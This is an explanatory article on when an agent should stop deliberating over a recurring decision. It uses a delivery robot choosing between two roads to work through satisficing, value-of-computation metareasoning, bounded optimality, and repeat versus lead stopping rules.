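# Stopping deliberation once a decision has stabilised, and the risk of habit-like behaviour

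## Why an agent would stop weighing a decision it keeps reaching

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Deliberation is the computation by which an agent compares the expected results of the available actions before choosing one. It takes time and energy, and an agent that repeatedly faces the same choice may deliberate each time only to reach the same answer. The agent can save time and energy by ending its deliberation early or by reusing an earlier answer. The risk is that it keeps acting on an answer that has gone out of date, because it no longer works the answer out afresh.

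### A robot and two roads

Each morning a delivery robot leaves its depot by road A or road B. A delivery is worth 10 to the robot's owner by road A and 8 by road B. A full deliberation, which considers traffic, weather and battery use for both roads, reduces the value of that day's delivery by 1. The robot deliberates on the first three mornings and chooses A each time. From the fourth morning on, it takes A without deliberating. It is following a repeat rule, under which it stops deliberating once it has reached the same decision k times in a row, here with k = 3.

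A robot that deliberates every morning nets 10 − 1 = 9 a day, or 900 over 100 mornings. The robot with the repeat rule nets 9 on each of the first three mornings and 10 on the other 97, for a total of 997. Most of the value of deliberating here comes from reusing the result. A robot that knew nothing about the roads and tossed a coin would also average 9 a day, so deliberating gains nothing over the coin if the result is used for only one morning. If the robot with the repeat rule had stopped deliberating after the first morning, it would have netted 999. The second and third deliberations lowered its total by 2 without changing its choice. Whether they were worth 2 as a check depends on how likely the first result was to be wrong, and on whether running the same computation again could have exposed the mistake.

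All of this assumes that the roads and the job stay the same. Suppose some weeks later road A floods, or the town improves road B, or the owner starts shipping glassware, which travels better on the smoother road B. The table gives invented payoffs for each case.

| What changes | Road A is worth | Road B is worth | Daily net if the robot keeps taking A | Daily net if it deliberates every morning |
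| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Road A floods | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| The town improves road B | 10 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| The goods are now fragile | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The flood causes the largest daily loss, but it is also the easiest change to notice, because the robot ends up standing in water. Nothing on road A shows that road B has improved, so a robot that never drives on B can go on missing 3 a day for years. In the glassware case, the roads are unchanged but the owner now values the outcomes differently. If the robot still scores its trips by punctuality, it will keep recording good trips even when customers receive broken glass.

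Daily deliberation can be the worse policy even when the unthinking robot misses a change. If road B had risen only to 10.5, a robot that deliberated every morning would net 9.5, less than the 10 that the unthinking robot gets on A. A robot that deliberated once, soon after the improvement, and then stuck to B would beat both. The owner therefore wants a robot that deliberates only when the answer has probably changed.

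### The cost that the standard theory leaves out

The 10 and the 8 are expected values. An action's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If a trip by road A has an 80% chance of arriving on time, worth 12, and a 20% chance of arriving late, worth 2, its expected value is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. The economist Herbert Simon wrote out the general rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which is to choose the action *a* with the largest sum of V(s) × Pₐ(s) over all possible outcomes *s*. Here V(s) is the payoff of outcome *s*, and Pₐ(s) is its probability if the agent does *a*.

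Simon then noted that an agent following this rule has to specify every possible outcome, put a definite payoff on each, rank any two of them consistently and attach probabilities to them all. He saw no evidence that people do or could do this in complex choices, though he argued from common experience, not experiments. To gauge the difficulty, he estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, from a middle-game chess position. When he tried a simpler procedure on two such positions, looking only for a clearly winning line, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations.

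Computation cost is whatever deliberation uses up (time, energy, money, missed opportunities), measured in the same units as the payoff of acting. Standard decision theory leaves it out. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, gave an example in 1967 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could repair the theory by including computation cost, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

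The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that, oddly, the theory's ideal agent would be foolish to spend effort deliberating. It knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it already knows how any calculation of expected utilities would come out. By that standard, the robot should not have deliberated even on the first morning. A real robot has to do the calculation at least once, but by the fourth morning it is in a similar position to the ideal agent, because it knows what the result will be if the inputs haven't changed.

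Bounded rationality is rationality judged by what an agent can achieve with limited time, memory and computing power. Simon, who coined the term, held that some of the fixed conditions of a choice lie inside the agent. He treated an animal's limits in computing as the same kind of constraint as its top speed, which limits the actions open to it. By this standard, a robot that takes road A without thinking may be doing very well, even though a robot that could compute instantly and without using any resources would never act that way.

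### Satisficing and type II rationality

Simon's own remedy was to lower the target. A satisficing agent (he introduced the word in 1956) examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the payoff it counts as good enough. His example is a house seller who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory and must answer each offer before the next one arrives. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A delivery robot with an aspiration level of 9 would settle on road A as soon as it had evaluated it, and might never evaluate B. After the flood, A would drop below 9 and the robot would start looking again, so satisficing gives some protection against bad news, but much less against missing good news. If road B rose to 13, or even 30, the robot would stay on A until its aspiration level had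 risen above 10.

The statistician I. J. Good kept maximum expected utility (utility being payoff as the agent values it) as the target in *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint of a paper that originated in a September 1951 lecture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he observed that applying the rules of rational behaviour itself takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. He later used the term "type II" rationality for maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to thinking. Type I rationality ignores that loss, so a type I robot compares 10 with 8 every morning. A type II robot compares ways of deciding and favours the repeat rule, which yields 997 over 100 unchanging mornings, while daily deliberation yields 900. But if road B is likely enough to have improved, the value of computation (the expected improvement in the chosen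 action from one more computation, minus the utility lost by computing) becomes positive, and the robot should think again.

The basic idea is older than either of them. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, traces it to a 1921 footnote in which the economist Frank Knight discusses a boy picking berries. The boy hardly weighs the next handful against the effort of picking it, and Knight approves, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Weatherson points out that this is close to incoherent, since whatever it is rational to do cannot also be irrational. Good's two types remove the paradox, because the boy can fall short of type I rationality and still may be perfectly rational by the type II standard.

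An agent may be unable to do the type II sum. Simon granted that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if the agent could measure the cost of finding alternatives on the same scale as the payoffs, but he objected that an organism does not generally know these costs. The house seller, for example, would need to know the probability distribution of offers for every later day, because his best acceptance price on a given day equals the sale price he can expect if he fails to sell that day and sets all his later prices optimally. A seller without this information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

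Counting the cost of deliberation also leads to a regress. In the version by the economist John Conlisk that Weatherson discusses, P is the original problem (which road to take) and F(P) is the problem of solving P with the cost of deliberation counted. But solving F(P) takes deliberation too, and counting that cost gives F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk replied that the later problems become so convoluted that the agent can safely ignore them. Weatherson objects that a problem can be convoluted to state and still matter, and that F(F(P)) may be harder to solve than P. He argues instead that a rational agent only has to follow the procedure that in fact solves F(P). The agent doesn't have to work out that the procedure is the right one, so the regress never starts.

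This does seem to stop the regress, but whether the robot with the repeat rule is rational now depends on how often roads and cargoes change in its town, which the robot may never find out. Somebody has to know this, and it will usually be the designer. Weatherson borrows a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who approaches the problem as someone building a machine with known limitations would. The machine needs rules, and it needs to know where they fail more than it needs to be able to reflect on them. For the robot, that might be as little as a note that "take road A" was worked out for dry weather and unbreakable goods.

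### Stopping within one decision and stopping across occasions

An agent can stop deliberating partway through a single decision because its provisional answer has stopped changing. For example, the robot might plan to simulate both trips a thousand times one morning, find A ahead after 200 runs and still ahead after 400, and stop there. Simon's chess player similarly stops searching once he finds a forced mate. He can be sure that more searching wouldn't find anything better than a forced mate, whereas the robot's remaining 600 runs might have put B ahead.

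Stopping across occasions means the agent no longer deliberates about a recurring choice and reuses the earlier result. On the fourth morning, for example, the robot runs no simulations.

Stopping across occasions carries the greater risk of habit, which is, roughly, behaviour that a situation prompts because of past repetition, whatever its outcome is now worth. When the robot quits after 400 runs, those runs have still used that morning's traffic and cargo and the owner's current instructions. At worst, the runs it skipped would have reversed the answer. When it reuses Wednesday's result the following spring, all the information behind that result dates from Wednesday. An instruction about fragile goods affects the decision when the robot compares payoffs, which it no longer does.

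Mistakes also last longer when the robot stores its decision. If an early stop sends the robot down road B when A was better, the owner loses 2 that day, but the robot deliberates afresh the next morning. If the robot stores that choice, the owner loses 2 every day. Experience may not correct the mistake. Simon observed that one way to learn what an option yields is to choose it, and that the experience may also change how much the agent values the outcome (people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some). A robot that only takes road A keeps its knowledge of A up to date but learns nothing new about B. The two kinds of stopping can also compound each other, because a robot that cuts its simulations short on three mornings and then stores the result will keep repeating whatever those simulations got wrong.

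An agent can reuse a decision and still check for problems, though. Weatherson describes a shopper, David, who always buys the same brands of chickpeas, milk and eggs. He doesn't look for the best can of chickpeas on the shelf, because although one is presumably slightly better than the rest, finding it would take more effort than the difference is worth. He takes the nearest can unless it is leaking or badly dented. With milk, which goes off more often, he reads the sell-by date, and with eggs he opens the carton and looks for cracks. His checks are small, but he does more when the risk is higher. The robot could similarly check the flood warnings and the cargo list before it sets off. That would catch the flood and the glassware but miss the improvement to road B.

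## How much one more computation is worth

David reads the sell-by date on his milk because he would put the carton back if the date had passed. If he were going to buy it anyway, even a glance at the date would waste his time. By 1991, Russell and Eric Wefald had applied the same reasoning to computer programs in their theory of rational metareasoning. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason and what to reason about. Its goal in their theory, as in Good's type II rationality, is to maximise the payoff of acting minus the cost of computing. Russell and Wefald added a way for a program to estimate, before running a computation, whether it would be worth running.

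### The formula and a worked example

*Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their 1991 definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations in that optimal sequence. If the agent will run just one more computation *c* and then act, this reduces to:

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) − cost(c)

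Q(a) is the agent's present estimate of what action *a* is worth, so maxₐ Q(a) is what it expects to get by acting at once. Q′(a) is the estimate it will have after the computation. The agent doesn't know what that will be, so it finds the value of the best action under each possible result and averages these values. E stands for this average. The last term is the computation cost. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and calculates again. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action with the highest estimate.

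Suppose the delivery robot values road A at 10 and road B at 8, and can run one traffic simulation of road B. The simulation has a 10% chance of raising the robot's estimate of B to 14, and otherwise lowers it to about 7.33. If the estimate rises, the robot switches to B and gains 4. If it falls, the robot takes A, as it would have done anyway, and gains nothing. The gross value of the simulation is therefore 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If running it reduces the robot's payoff by 0.3, the simulation is worth running, for a net gain of 0.1. If the reduction is 0.5, the robot would lose 0.1 on average and should take road A without running the simulation.

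The figure of 7.33 follows from the others because the possible new estimates must average to the present one (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 7.33 is about 8). A robot that expected the simulation to raise its estimate of B should raise the estimate straight away. All of the simulation's value comes from the chance that the robot will change its action. The simulation is worth running when 0.3 is deducted for it, yet it leaves the robot's choice unchanged nine times out of ten. An agent should therefore expect runs of unchanged decisions even if every one of its computations was worth running.

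A computation about road A could also be worthwhile if it might lower A's estimate below 8. In either case, its value depends on how far the estimate could move compared with the gap between the two roads. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, though the paper dates from around 1990) gives the gross value of examining a rival option as the integral of p(x)(x − α) over all x above α, where α is the value of the current best option and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimate. If the robot's new estimate of road B would follow a bell curve centred on 8, and α is 10, the computation is worth less than 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.17 with a standard deviation of 2, and about 0.79 with a standard deviation of 4.

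Some computations have a gross value of exactly zero. Russell calls part of a search irrelevant if no change in its result could alter which move currently looks best. A weather forecast for road B is irrelevant if even perfect weather would leave B below 10. The robot should then skip the forecast, even if it would learn a lot from it.

Russell tested these ideas on the board game Othello, against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect its choice. He set the penalty for time so that his program would play at least as well as its opponent. Against a search six moves deep, it won six games and lost two while examining about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are weak evidence of playing strength, and Russell called the results preliminary, but the reduction in positions examined is too large to be due to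 luck.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

Russell's program valued each computation as though the program would act immediately afterwards. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald had already shown that this single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Their earlier Othello program also soundly beat alpha-beta, even though it relied on the same assumption.

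A slight change to the robot's problem shows what goes wrong. Road A is still worth 10. Road B is worth 8 plus two unknown parts, one for roadworks and one for a charging point, and each part is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. The robot can check either part, but each check subtracts 0.1 from the value it ends up with. A single check moves its estimate of B to 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so no single check can change its choice, and each has a value of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore takes A without checking either part.

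A better plan is to check one part, and to check the other only if the first result is good.

| First check | Second check | Probability | Road B is worth | Choice | Gain over taking A at once | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 1/4 | 11 | B | 1 | 0.2 |
| Good | Bad | 1/4 | 8 | A | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bad | Not run | 1/2 | 6.5 on average | A | 0 | 0.1 |

The plan gains 0.25 on average, minus an expected 0.15 for the checks, for a net value of 0.10. Always running both checks would net only 0.05, so part of the benefit comes from being able to stop after a bad first result.

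After the first check, the robot still chooses A whatever it found. If it counts this as a repeat of the same decision and follows a repeat rule with k = 2, it will stop. But if the first result was good, the second check has a 50% chance of gaining 1, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, more than anything else the robot could have computed that morning. More computation can therefore be worthwhile even when the decision hasn't changed. The robot could have seen this from its estimates, because the gap between the roads had shrunk from 2 to 0.5, but a rule based only on the decision doesn't use that information.

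The value of one computation can depend on whether others will follow. *Learning to select computations* gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, using slow simulations of the damage. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit does so much harm that one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, though two or more might be. If she values each simulation as if it were her last, she may not run any. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) says the same is true in planning, where the value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on whether the agent will go on to explore others.

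In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) compared when the one-step rule stops with when the best possible policy would. They model thinking as a series of moves between states, where a state is the set of results the agent has so far. Each computation moves the agent to a new state and reduces its reward by *c*, and stopping yields the expected value of the best action given those results. They prove that the optimal policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every state that further computation could lead to. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because a good first check leads to a state in which the rule would run the second.

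In one of their tests, with 25 options, the one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation shrank. It quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and it stopped there however small the penalty was. Hay and colleagues did much better with a policy they call blinkered, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time. A blinkered robot would find the two-check plan, since both checks are about road B.

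They also show that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information (the average gain from learning every option's true payoff without any computation) divided by *c*. For the robot, perfect information about road B is worth 0.25, so with *c* at 0.1 per check it should run no more than 2.5 checks on average. If *c* were above 0.25, the limit would be below one, so the robot shouldn't start checking.

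This limits the average, but a particular decision can take far longer. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its final payoff. For a suitable reduction, the best policy is to keep simulating while the number of simulated successes minus failures is −1, 0 or 1. If successes and failures keep alternating, the agent keeps simulating and can end up losing more than the decision was worth. Continuing is still rational, because an agent with fifty successes and fifty failures has learned nothing about which rate is right. It faces the same choice as it did at the start, and it cannot recover what it has already lost.

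### Planners that always have an answer ready

An agent can stop deliberating at any time only if it already has a usable answer. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* defines anytime algorithms as "algorithms that return some answer for any allocation of time". An anytime route planner might find a passable route within a second and shorten it over the next minute. If a van has to leave after ten seconds, it takes the best route found so far.

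The simplest way to control such a planner is to fix its running time in advance. The alternative is monitoring, in which the agent checks the planner's progress and decides whether to let it continue. Suppose that the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9 after one minute and is always worth 9.5 after two, and that each minute of planning subtracts 1 from that value. Always stopping after one minute yields a net value of 7 on average, and always running for two yields 7.5. If the robot checks its plan after the first minute, it can stop if the plan is worth 9, for a net value of 8, and continue if it is worth 7, for a net value of 7.5. The average is then 7.75, so monitoring is worthwhile as long as the check itself subtracts less than 0.25.

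To decide when to stop planning, the robot must know how its planner tends to improve. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) discusses a 2001 method by Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein that uses a performance profile, a statistical model of how the quality of a planner's solution changes with running time. The agent uses this model, built from records of earlier runs, to work out the best time to stop planning and act. Because the method looks several steps ahead, it can keep a planner running through a stretch without progress if the profile shows that improvement usually follows. But looking far ahead takes a lot of computation, so the method works only over short horizons.

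The one-step rule is optimal when each extra computation helps less than the one before and uses at least as many resources, but Budd and colleagues point out that real planners rarely improve so smoothly. A motion planner may make small improvements to one route for a long time, then find a much better one that passes an obstacle on the other side. Just before it found the better route, its answer would have looked settled.

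It can also be hard to estimate what a program gives up by continuing to deliberate. In experiments with the board game Go, Hay and colleagues let their program save unused simulations for later moves, so running one more now meant giving up whatever it would have been worth later in the game. They doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, so they tried a range of fixed values and kept one that won games. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program beat a version with standard search in 64% of games on a small board. Stopping early helped most when the number of simulations per move was moderate. With very few simulations, the program chose poor moves if it stopped early, and with very many, it gained little from having more of them later.

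### Choosing the program in advance

So far the agent has had to judge each computation as it comes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), have the designer choose the agent's program instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program scores at least as well, on average over the situations it will face, as any other program its hardware could run. The best program is the *l* that maximises V(l, M, **E**), the expected payoff of running *l* on machine M across the probability-weighted set of environments **E**.

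The definition rules out programs that would be ideal only if computing took no time. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it loses on time under tournament rules. Some program that fits on the machine must have the best expected score in tournament play, and that program is bounded-optimal even if it sometimes plays a poor move.

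They prove a simple result for agents that face a series of separate decisions, each drawn from the same unchanging distribution, when each unit of time lowers the payoff by a fixed amount *c*. If the designer has several decision procedures, each with a known average quality *q* and running time *t*, the best program uses only the procedure with the highest q − ct. For the robot, suppose that road A floods on a fraction *p* of mornings, independently from day to day, and is then worth 0. If the robot always takes A, it gets 10(1 − p) on average. If it first reads the flood warning, which subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, and takes B when A is flooded, it gets 10(1 − p) + 8p − 0.1. Reading the warning is better if *p* is above 1.25%. If floods are rarer than that, a robot that always takes A is the better design, although it will sometimes drive into a flood.

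So an agent can be bounded-optimal without deliberating at all. But this result holds only while the distribution stays the same. After a lasting improvement to road B, a program that had been the best available would no longer be the best. The designer also has to know *p*. Russell and Subramanian's standard defines the best program, but they solve the problem of finding it only for simple kinds of program.

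### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the regress that Conlisk and Weatherson discussed arises here too. In the first example, the robot's simulation had a net value of 0.1 after a deduction of 0.3 for running it. If working this out requires a further deduction of 0.15, the robot ends up 0.05 worse off than if it had left at once.

Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* considers two strategies for dealing with the regress. One is to weaken the norms of rationality for limited agents. The other, the "way of indirection", makes the rationality of an agent's behaviour depend on the rationality of the deliberation behind it. Bounded optimality is similar in spirit to the second, since it judges the program rather than each action. It also makes the regress matter less. If a designer puts 50 units of effort into comparing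 programs for a robot that will make 1,000 deliveries, that adds only 0.05 units per delivery. The designer could still question whether 50 units was the right amount, but the stakes per delivery are small.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues work out how hard it is to get the amount of thinking exactly right for agents that plan while their surroundings change, such as a Mars rover facing an approaching sandstorm. The rover's planning problem is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action has a numerical penalty and leads to new states with known probabilities. At each step the rover can follow its current plan, or it can idle and let its planning algorithm run a little longer while the storm gets nearer. The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the algorithm has got. Lin and colleagues combine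 the two into a larger Markov decision process whose solution gives the best times to think and to act.

Their main theorem is that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one with the same algorithm, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the work of planning. They also show that the metareasoning problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

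Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". "At most polynomially harder" still means substantial extra computation, so the rover has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, and the regress begins again. Their proof also runs the planning algorithm to the end and records every stage, by which time the rover has a finished plan and no longer needs to know when to stop planning. The proof assumes that the rover knows in advance how its algorithm will progress on the problem. Without that knowledge, the rover would have to learn by trial and error.

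They therefore return to a one-step approximation but recalculate it at every step, so a rover that acts now can still think later. This approach performed well in their tests. Thinking later doesn't help in a one-off choice between roads, because a robot already halfway along A gains nothing from learning that B was better. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), other recent studies have also largely relied on greedy or approximate solutions or kept to small problems.

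### Learned policies and cheap rules

An agent that cannot calculate the best stopping policy may be able to learn a good one. *Learning to select computations* presents a method for doing this. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of continuing optimally is at least the benefit of acting after one more computation and at most the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of quantities like these, minus a penalty for future computation, and finds the weights by trying them out on many practice problems.

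In the robot's two-check problem, the lower quantity is 0 and the upper one is 0.25. With an allowance of 0.15 for future computation, any weight above 0.6 on the upper quantity would make the robot run its first check, whereas it never runs that check under the one-step rule. On a set of problems about choosing between uncertain options, the learned policy achieved 99.1% of the best possible score. It outperformed the one-step rule, a policy of always computing for as long as possible, and a standard deep-learning method that had far more training.

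These were small problems for which the researchers could calculate the best score. Budd and colleagues object that the method scales poorly and needs perfect knowledge of how each computation will change the agent's beliefs, which isn't available in practice. They train a neural network to decide whether to continue, using rough signs of progress, such as the number of simulated trips so far, and facts about the problem, such as a car's top speed. Training takes a lot of computation, but using the trained network takes very little. The network also has to learn to estimate how good the current plan is, because with many planners the true value of a plan isn't available until planning has finished.

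How well a learned policy works depends on how closely its practice problems match the ones it is later used on. If the town changes, a robot may continue to stop deliberating at what used to be the right moment. Both its rule for when to think and its choice of road are then out of date.

A repeat rule only requires the robot to remember its last choice and keep a count. The robot needs no estimate of what the next computation might reveal, no performance profile and no practice problems, and it can apply the rule even if it has no idea how good its plan is. Counting takes so little computation that the robot can do it every time, so the regress hardly matters in practice.

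Counting can even be the best policy. In Hay and colleagues' example with the uncertain success rate, the agent should stop as soon as the numbers of simulated successes and failures differ by two. This is close to a lead rule, which stops deliberation once the agent has chosen one option *m* more times than its rival. Counting works there because every simulation is an independent piece of evidence, and the agent knows how much each one should shift its beliefs. A robot that runs the same calculation three times on the same traffic data will get three matching answers, but the second and third add no evidence about the roads.

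## What reaching the same decision several times shows

Repeating a deliberation gives an agent evidence only if the answer could have been different. Suppose the delivery robot judges each road from a small random sample of simulated trips, so its answer can vary even when its traffic data stay the same. One road is better, but the robot initially has no idea which. Each deliberation independently picks the better road with probability p and the worse road with probability q = 1 − p. Under these assumptions, the repeat rule is a statistical test, and a formula gives the chance that the road the robot settles on after k matching answers is the better one.

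### The repeat rule

The chance of stopping on the better road is:

pᵏ⁻¹(1 − qᵏ) / (pᵏ⁻¹ + qᵏ⁻¹ − pᵏ⁻¹qᵏ⁻¹)

A University of Colorado exercise is to prove a more general version, with a hint to start from the first result. Just after the robot begins a new run of right answers, it needs k − 1 more to stop on the better road, which has probability pᵏ⁻¹. If a wrong answer comes first, the robot either stops on the worse road, with probability qᵏ⁻¹, or gets a right answer and is back where it was. The denominator is the chance that it stops on either road before returning to that position, and the pᵏ⁻¹ in the numerator is the chance that it stops on the better one. The factor 1 − qᵏ is the chance that the robot ever gets a right answer to start from, because it stops without one only if its first k answers are all wrong.

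A robot that is right 90% of the time and waits for three matching answers in a row chooses the better road about 99.7% of the time. If each deliberation is right only 60% of the time, the same rule leads it to the better road 73% of the time. Requiring five matching answers raises that to 84.5%, but the robot then needs 25 deliberations on average, according to a formula by Freiberg, Heuberger and Prodinger (2017) that works for any number of options. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 21 here, so the robot will sometimes need more than 50 deliberations.

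This much deliberation is worthwhile only if the robot will reuse the answer for long enough. In the original example, the roads differ in value by 2 and each deliberation uses up 1. Raising accuracy from 60% to 84.5% gains about 0.49 per delivery, so the robot needs about 49 mornings to recover the value used up by the 24 extra deliberations.

### The lead rule

Under the lead rule, the robot stops when it has picked one road m more times than the other. With p = 0.6, each pick of road A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each pick of B divides them by 1.5. Opposite picks cancel out, so only the lead matters. A lead of 4 makes the odds 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, whether the tally is 4 to 0 or 24 to 20. The rule's accuracy is 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵐ), where q = 1 − p, which gives 83.5% for p = 0.6 and m = 4.

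The robot deliberates an average of 13.4 times before it stops, little more than half as many as under the repeat rule, for about the same accuracy. With each deliberation, the better road gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 picks on average. When the robot stops, that road is 4 picks ahead in 83.5% of cases and 4 behind in the rest, so its average lead is 2.68 picks. Dividing 2.68 by 0.2 gives the 13.4 deliberations.

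The lead rule is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, applied to this case. The test updates the odds after every observation and stops when they cross a fixed threshold in either direction. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

| Rule | p | Chance of ending on the better road | Average number of deliberations |
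| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat, k = 3 | 0.9 | 99.7% | 3.7 |
| Lead, m = 3 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| Repeat, k = 3 | 0.6 | 72.9% | 6.6 |
| Repeat, k = 5 | 0.6 | 84.5% | 25.0 |
| Lead, m = 4 | 0.6 | 83.5% | 13.4 |
| Lead, m = 5 | 0.6 | 88.4% | 19.2 |
| Repeat, k = 10 | 0.6 | 97.5% | 401 |
| Lead, m = 9 | 0.6 | 97.5% | 43 |

The repeat rule wastes evidence because the robot resets its count whenever the answer changes. Suppose k = 5 and the robot gets four As and then a B, three times over. A has come out 12 times and B only 3, so the odds in favour of A are about 38 to 1, but the robot has to start counting again. It can even stop on the less likely answer. If it gets four Bs, one A, four more Bs and then five As, it stops on A, although B is ahead by eight to six and is still favoured at 2.25 to 1.

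The waste grows quickly with k. At p = 0.6, each extra repeat required between k = 3 and k = 10 lengthens the average wait by roughly 70 to 100%, whereas each extra unit of lead required adds about five or six deliberations. At p = 0.9, deliberation is reliable enough that the answer seldom changes, so little is wasted and the two rules are almost equally good.

The repeat rule's low memory use matters only when there are more than two roads. With two, the lead rule needs only one number, the current lead, but with twenty it needs a tally for each road. The repeat rule also works without a model of the noise in the robot's deliberations, which Wald's general test needs to convert each result into odds. With either the repeat rule or the lead rule, the robot still needs to know p to work out how far to trust its final answer. The repeat rule also forgets old answers, which helps if the better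 road changes while the robot is deliberating, because under a lead rule the outdated answers stay in the tally until new ones cancel them.

### When the answers are not independent

All these figures assume independence. Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, defines results as mutually independent if the probability of every combination is the product of the separate probabilities. For example, if the robot picks road A in 70% of its deliberations, three independent deliberations should all pick A about 34% of the time (0.7³). The robot can't infer independence from the accuracy of a single deliberation, because two variables with the same distribution may or may not be independent, as Feller notes. Checking the results in pairs isn't enough either, since he constructs three variables of which any two are independent, even though the first two together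 determine the third.

In Feller's account, dependence is strongest when one result uniquely determines the other. This happens when a robot repeats the same calculation on the same data, with no random sampling. If its method gets 60% of such problems right, its accuracy is still 60% after five matching answers, whereas the formula would give 84.5%. The four extra deliberations could only have revealed a fault in carrying out the calculation, such as a memory error. The robot would learn more by using a different method or collecting new data.

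Deliberations can also vary and still share a bias. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's map contains an error that makes it pick the worse road every time. With a sound map, each deliberation is independently right 90% of the time. The probability that the robot's first answer is right is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the second answer matches, this rises to 87.0%. Each further match lowers it, to 86.7% after three matching answers, 84% after five and 76% after ten. A robot with a sound map would probably have given at least one wrong answer in ten deliberations, so an unbroken run of matches makes a map error more likely.

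This decline depends on the robot knowing that sound deliberations go wrong one time in ten. If it might be more reliable than that, a long run of matching decisions would also be evidence of its reliability. But whatever value of k the robot uses, it will end on the worse road at least 10% of the time, because repeating the deliberation doesn't correct the map. The robot also can't detect a bias from how often its answers agree. Two independent deliberations agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

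When the robot deliberates on different days, it has new traffic reports and weather data, so its answers are closer to independent. They can still share a bias, because three mornings in the same dry week have similar weather, and the robot uses the same map and the same way of scoring trips each day. A robot that scores trips only by punctuality could recommend road A for glassware on a hundred different mornings.

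When the robot uses new observations each day, the better road may also change from day to day. If a market blocks road A on Fridays, the robot can deliberate perfectly on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, choose A each time, and still be wrong to reuse that answer on Friday. Both counting rules treat disagreement as noise. If the robot deliberated on Friday and chose B, the lead rule would weigh that answer against the earlier choices of A, even though only B was based on Friday's traffic.

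### Close calls and hidden stakes

A settled decision is stable, in that more deliberation of the same kind no longer changes it, but it can still be wrong. An unstable decision may not be worth settling. If road A is worth 10 and road B 9.9, small samples of simulated trips will favour each road about half the time. The repeat rule with k = 5 then takes about 31 deliberations on average and does little better than a coin toss. But the robot loses only 0.1 if it picks the worse road, so it should take either road and leave. A robot that only counts answers deliberates longest when the options are nearly equal, which is when the choice matters least. An agent that estimated the value of computation would stop sooner, because that value depends on the payoffs.

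The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a trip by road A is normally worth 10, but one trip in 200 ends in the river and loses 1,000. Road A is then worth an average of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, well below road B's 8. If the robot simulates 20 random trips by road A each time it deliberates, about 90% of its deliberations will include no accident and will favour A. The deliberations are independent and share no faulty map, but each has less than a 10% chance of being right. With k = 3, the robot stops on road A 99.7% of the time, because the repeat rule makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right.

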